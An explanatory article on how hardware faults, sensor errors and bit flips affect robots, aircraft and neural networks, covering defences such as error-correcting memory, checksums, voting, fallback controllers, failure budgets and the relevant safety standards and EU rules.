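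Faulty sensor data contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. In both cases, the computer and control surfaces were working, but one sensor falsely indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow. The flight software relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Training with noisy readings doesn't necessarily prepare a robot for a sensor that is completely wrong. Gravina and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the joint angles during training. A frozen sensor could be wrong by far more, and always in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues leave combined sensor and motor faults to future work.

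Damage to the body can also make readings from an undamaged sensor misleading. Many walking robots estimate their speed from the movement of their legs, on the assumption that a foot on the ground stays still. This assumption can fail when a robot with two dead legs drags its body, so Turrisi and colleagues trained a network to estimate speed without relying on it.

A robot can tolerate a false reading more easily if it has another source of the same information. In 2022, Miki and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with terrain maps that were sometimes badly wrong. It learned to rely more on feedback from its legs when this feedback contradicted the map, for example in deep snow that looked like solid ground. Kyon had no terrain map in its real-world test, so Gravina and colleagues set the terrain input to zero. This was harmless because the floor was flat, but the same input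 would have been false on stairs.

Insects can walk with much less feedback from their legs, though less well. *Quantification of gait parameters in freely walking wild type and sensory deprived Drosophila melanogaster* reports that blocking the sense of leg position made fruit flies' steps less precise, especially at low speed. Feedback may matter less at high speed because a step can end before a correction arrives. According to *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model*, fast-running cockroaches rely mainly on signals from the central nervous system and on body mechanics, whereas slow-walking stick insects depend heavily on feedback.

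### What an injured animal brings to the problem

Kane and colleagues' tarantulas had never practised walking with missing legs, but their ancestors probably often lost legs. Between 5% and 40% of spiders observed in the wild are missing at least one leg, as were 69% of the harvestmen that Escalante and colleagues surveyed. Natural selection has therefore had many chances to favour nervous systems and bodies that cope with this injury. Evolution resembles training with simulated faults in this way, so an animal's quick recovery from a common injury doesn't show that it could handle any injury equally well.

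Pain gives animals another advantage by discouraging them from putting weight on an injured leg and making it worse. It also interferes with movement, which is why Atherton, in *Robot Learns To Walk With Damaged Legs*, calls it good that robots don't feel pain. But Cully and colleagues' walking robot chose gaits only by speed, so it could have chosen one that widened a crack in a damaged leg. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this problem by rewarding gentler footsteps in training, because a faulty joint could cause impacts of up to 2,000 newtons, about twice TOCABI's weight. The reward applies only during training, so it gives the finished robot no signal that a particular part is getting worse.

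Animals can also keep learning after the first recovery. A trained policy usually has fixed weights, so it may respond to a fault within a fraction of a second but be no better at handling it a week later. Cully and colleagues' robot does learn after being damaged, but only by choosing among gaits it already has. Jean-Baptiste Mouret, one of its developers, told Communications of the ACM that such a robot could limp back to its base but would need repairs to return to full speed.

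## Detecting faults and containing them in deployed agents

Most hardware faults in a deployed agent do no harm, but no practical defence catches all the others. Engineers therefore combine checks on the computed values, which use memory and computing time, with a separate system that stops a wrong movement from hurting anyone. That system needs a safe action to switch to, which a robot arm usually has but an aircraft doesn't.

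### Protecting the stored weights

Error-correcting memory typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, so it needs 12.5% more memory. It can repair one flipped bit in each of these groups, but not two. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, points out that it also doesn't cover flips inside the processor, such as in registers and cache memory.

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reviews a defence that replaces the least significant bit of every weight with a parity bit. If the parity is wrong, the program sets the weight to zero. With this defence, an image-recognising transformer kept its accuracy above 85% when up to 2 in every 100,000 bits were flipped. The method needs no extra memory, but it misses two flips in the same weight. It could also make a mild error much worse in a language model, because setting a super weight to zero destroys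 the model.

A crude repair can do more harm than the fault. Liu and Chen tested RADAR, an existing defence that checks weights in groups of 512 and suppresses any group that fails. With 0.03% of the bits flipped, each of four language models collapsed in all 1,000 trials with RADAR, compared with 0.1% to 3.4% of trials without any defence. At that rate, an average group contains 1.2 flipped bits, so RADAR was probably suppressing much of the model. It protected several models better when only a few bits were flipped.

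### Limiting how large a number can get

A range limit caps or discards any value far outside the range that a network produces in normal use. In 2021, Zitao Chen and colleagues reported that range limits made eight networks 3 to 50 times as resilient to momentary faults, with no loss of accuracy and very little extra computing.

Range limits don't help when the wrong number has an ordinary size, as nearly all the corrupted values did in Tung and colleagues' simulations of permanent GPU faults. Language models also need a few very large values, called super activations, to work. A limit low enough to catch most errors would remove these too, so engineers have to set different limits for different parts of the model.

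Using integers is another way to limit the size of numbers. In a study of flipped bits in three language models, Huang and colleagues ran the vulnerable down-projections of one model, Phi, in 8-bit integers and left the rest in float16. This raised accuracy on the science test ARC from 81.76% to 83.01% after a fault, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% without one.

The change therefore raises accuracy by 1.25 points when there is a fault and lowers it by 0.81 points when there isn't. It raises average accuracy only if faults affect more than 39% of answers (0.81 ÷ 2.06), and no usable computer fails that often. A designer might still accept the loss to prevent rare disasters, but we can't tell from average accuracy whether the change prevents them.

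### Checking the arithmetic

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying a matrix of inputs, A, by a matrix of weights, W, to get a matrix of outputs, Y. A checksum tests the result without repeating the whole multiplication. If **1**ᵀ is a row of ones, then **1**ᵀA adds up each column of A, and a correct result satisfies

(**1**ᵀA)W = **1**ᵀY.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its columns add up to 62 and 72. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying (4, 6) by W also gives 62 and 72. If a fault turns the 43 into 51, the first column of Y adds up to 70 instead of 62, and the program detects the mismatch.

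This check misses flips in stored weights, because both sides of the equation use the same W. Engineers can catch these flips with a similar check that uses totals calculated from the weights before deployment. Rounding also makes the two sides differ slightly, so the program must ignore small differences and may miss small errors.

The check adds roughly one row to A, so the relative increase in computation depends on how many rows A already has. Processing a 1,000-token prompt takes about 0.1% more multiplication. When the model generates one token for one user, A has a single row, so the check repeats the entire multiplication.

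Huang and colleagues reduced the amount of checking by limiting it to multiplications that shorten a list of numbers or keep it the same length. These made up 31% to 32% of the matrix arithmetic in the three models, though that share does not measure how much the checks slow a model down. Protecting these multiplications prevented between 80% (Google's model on a programming test) and 90% (Phi on school mathematics) of the accuracy loss caused by faults.

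### Repeating a calculation and taking a vote

Huang and colleagues also generated the first token of each answer twice and started again if the two tokens differed. This caught 82.2% of the faults that lowered accuracy and delayed the first token by only 3.37%. The second attempt takes little compute because it reuses the key-value cache, but this means an error in the cache can produce the same wrong token both times, as can a flipped weight. The test included only faults up to the first token, so the 82.2% does not cover faults later in an answer.

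A robot would have to repeat more of its calculations, because every movement matters, not just the first. Calculating each movement twice would roughly double the computing and could delay the robot's reactions.

With three copies of a calculation, a computer can correct an error by taking a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

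3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in 1,000, this is about three in a million. The method requires three times the computing, plus a component to compare the results, which can itself fail.

The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Three copies of one neural network get the same inputs wrong, and a broken camera gives all of them bad images. Using three different networks reduces the problem only if they make different mistakes, and networks trained on the same images often make the same ones.

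Voting can protect individual numbers as well as whole computers. The landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, which Daniels helped write, kept three copies of all critical data. One copy had every bit flipped, so a fault that wrote the same value to all three places would still produce a mismatch.

### Making the network itself more tolerant

Dropout trains a network to tolerate missing units but not a single enormous weight, and there is little evidence that it protects against real hardware faults. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation* (Senysh and Bychkov, 2025) concludes that a network trained with dropout keeps its accuracy when up to 15% of its units fail, but the network tested has only 20 hidden units, so 15% is three units. The paper also proposes running each unit on its own microcomputer, at $2 to $5 apiece, which would be impractical for a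 large language model.

Engineers can also inject faults during training, as they do to prepare robots for broken joints. This works best for the faults included in the training, and it can make a robot perform worse when it is undamaged. Training a large model stored as 8-bit integers with random bit flips would be inefficient, because nearly all of the flips have no serious effect.

Liu and Chen's rotation, which spreads unusually large inputs across many numbers, needs no further training. On an Nvidia H200 chip processing eight texts at once, it made reading a prompt 5.2% to 14.1% slower and generating a token 0.5% to 9.8% slower. It needed less than 0.6% more storage. An existing rotation that other researchers designed to help compress models worked equally well against random flips, so some compressed models may already have this protection.

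Rotation also made the models harder to break with deliberately chosen bit flips. Without rotation, each of the eight models failed after 18 or fewer flips. With it, six withstood 100, and the other two failed after 79 and 99. But Liu and Chen flipped bits only in the main weight matrices, and an attacker could instead target the numbers that set the quantization steps.

When a network starts giving bad answers, Karamat and colleagues suggest comparing its internal values with those of a clean copy to locate the faulty block. Only that block's weights then need to be compared. If there is no clean copy, they turn each block's contribution up and down, measure how much the prediction error changes, and weaken the most sensitive block. Testing eight settings per block takes at least 256 runs for a 32-block model. This second method might misidentify a healthy block as faulty, since some blocks,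 especially the first, are unusually important even in an undamaged model.

### Handing control to something simpler

A robot in the middle of a movement has no time for such a search. Instead, an independent monitor can track the robot and switch to a simpler controller before the robot becomes dangerous. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described this approach in 2001 as a way to use complicated software without trusting it completely. The simple controller may be slow or clumsy, but engineers can test it thoroughly and sometimes prove that it is safe.

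The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a delivery robot travels at speed v, the monitor takes time t to react, and the brakes reduce the robot's speed by b every second. The robot must brake when an obstacle is no further away than

vt + v²/(2b).

At 2 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and b = 2, this distance is 1.2 metres. If the monitor takes a second to react, the distance is 3 metres, and the robot has to brake for many obstacles it could have steered around.

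A monitor can detect a wrong movement without identifying its cause, so it can catch the effects of silent data corruption that every other check has missed. It needs its own processor, memory and power supply, and preferably its own sensors, because one fault could otherwise disable both the monitor and the robot's main controller. It can't catch mistakes that stay within its limits, which could include a reversed gripper command like OpenVLA's.

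The safe response for a robot arm is usually to stop. Many industrial arms have brakes that engage when the power fails and hold the arm in place. But stopping can be harmful if the arm is pinning someone against a wall.

A walking humanoid may fall if it simply stops. Its body behaves roughly like an upright pole balanced on one end. If the pole starts with a small lean θ₀, after t seconds the lean is about

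θ₀ × cosh(t√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height of the centre of mass, and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With h at 0.9 metres, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 14 degrees in one second. The backup controller therefore has to keep the robot balanced until it can crouch or sit down, which requires working motors and sensors.

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so if enough of an Airbus A320's computers or sensors fail, its controls switch to simpler modes. The aircraft first loses some of the automatic protections that keep it within safe limits. In a still simpler mode, the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly. The aircraft becomes harder to fly, but the pilots can still control it.

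### The Airbus recall of November 2025

Switching between controllers can itself be dangerous. When the JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down in October 2025, control was probably passing from one of its elevator and aileron computers to another. This preliminary information comes from *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

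On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that the flight controls were vulnerable to solar radiation. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that the problem could affect about 6,000 jets. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to fix each affected aircraft before its next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The main remedy was returning to the previous software version, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still bans the vulnerable one. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC.

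SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible causes of the incident on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a particle strike. If a particle did cause the incident, it was more likely a cosmic ray than a solar particle, because the Sun was not producing a burst of high-energy particles that day.

Daniels suspects that the newer software didn't keep three copies of critical data and included a function that the aircraft's other computers did not cross-check. Daniels acknowledges that this is a guess, but it would explain why changing the software was enough. Particles can still flip bits in a computer running the older version, but that version may prevent a flipped bit from moving the elevators.

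Wrong data can have a similar effect without any particle strike. In 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three sensor units had produced false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow, and two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the flight computers to push the nose down. Investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely. The A330 had spare sensor units and computers, but the software still acted on the false readings.

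### A failure budget

A failure budget estimates how many harmful faults a fleet will have:

memory size × error rate × share uncorrected × share harmful × fleet hours.

SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 memory errors an hour per gigabyte at flight altitude during the peak of the November 2025 solar storm. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft each carrying a neural network with 7 gigabytes of weights would together have about 420,000 flipped bits after an hour (7 × 60 × 1,000). If error correction failed to repair one in 1,000 of them, which is only an assumption, about 420 would remain.

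The number of harmful faults depends on the share of these flips that cause harm, which differed enormously between two studies. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a random flip in one of Phi's float16 weights lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, so it spoiled about 1.6% of answers. In Liu and Chen's random-flip trials on Qwen2.5-7B, which used 8-bit integer weights, the harmful share was about 2.2 in a billion, assuming a single flip caused each collapse.

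| Share of flips that do harm | Where the share comes from | Harmful flips without error correction | Harmful flips with error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Wrong answers in Phi, Huang and colleagues | 6,720 | 6.7 |
| 1 in a million | Assumed for comparison | 0.42 | 0.0004 |
| 2.2 in a billion | Collapse of Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |

The highest and lowest estimates of the share of faults that cause harm differ by a factor of about seven million. Part of the gap comes from the number format and part from the definition of harm, since a model can give a wrong answer without collapsing. An engineer who used an estimate from a different model, format or task could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

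If engineers flip 1,000 random bits one at a time and see no harm, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 0.3% of flips are harmful. In the example, that would allow up to 1,260 harmful flips without error correction. To show that the share is below one in a million, they would need about three million flips with no harmful result.

On the ground, the number of flips depends heavily on the type of memory. ByteDance's servers had 0.07 errors per memory device per month. At that rate, 1,000 robots with one device each would have 840 errors a year. Huawei's accelerators had 35 errors per device per month, a rate that would give the same robots 420,000 errors a year, as many as the aircraft in the storm. Those errors would probably be concentrated in a few bad devices, so replacing these could help more than protecting every robot equally.

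Many of the 420 remaining flips would cause a shutdown instead of a wrong calculation, because a program usually stops when error correction detects a double flip. A shutdown is usually acceptable for a robot arm, but an aircraft would need another computer to take over at once.

The budget doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. Close to 100% of those flips are harmful, and a few are enough, however rare natural errors are.

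### What the rules require

The main standard for failures of car electronics is ISO 26262 (current edition 2018). It grades hazards from A to D. For a grade D hazard, such as a sudden loss of steering, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A million cars each driven 400 hours a year could therefore have up to four such failures a year. At least 99% of individual hardware faults must also be either unable to cause the hazard directly or covered by a safety mechanism. Calculating this percentage for a neural network again requires knowing which faults are harmless.

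ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers problems that a hardware standard would miss, such as training data that leave out important situations. Manufacturers have to set and justify their own safety targets for the network, so the document does not specify how many bit flips a driving model must survive.

The EU's AI Act is broader but less exact. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. They may use backups to achieve this, but don't have to. Manufacturers must state how accurate a system is, but not how accurate it remains after a fault. Systems must also resist attackers who exploit their weaknesses. The article's examples include poisoned training data and misleading inputs, but not flipped weights.

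*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements.

The regulation also means that Article 15 will not apply directly to robots sold as machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft already had similar separate arrangements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI is increasingly replacing mechanical safeguards, and its failure could injure or kill workers. The regulation calls for a consistent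 level of protection, so the effect on safety will depend on how closely the new machinery requirements follow the AI Act.

Neither Article 15 nor the two car standards specifies a search for the few bit flips that would harm a neural network most. A manufacturer could flip 1,000 random bits in a robot's model and truthfully report that they had no effect, even if three chosen flips would make the robot fail every time.
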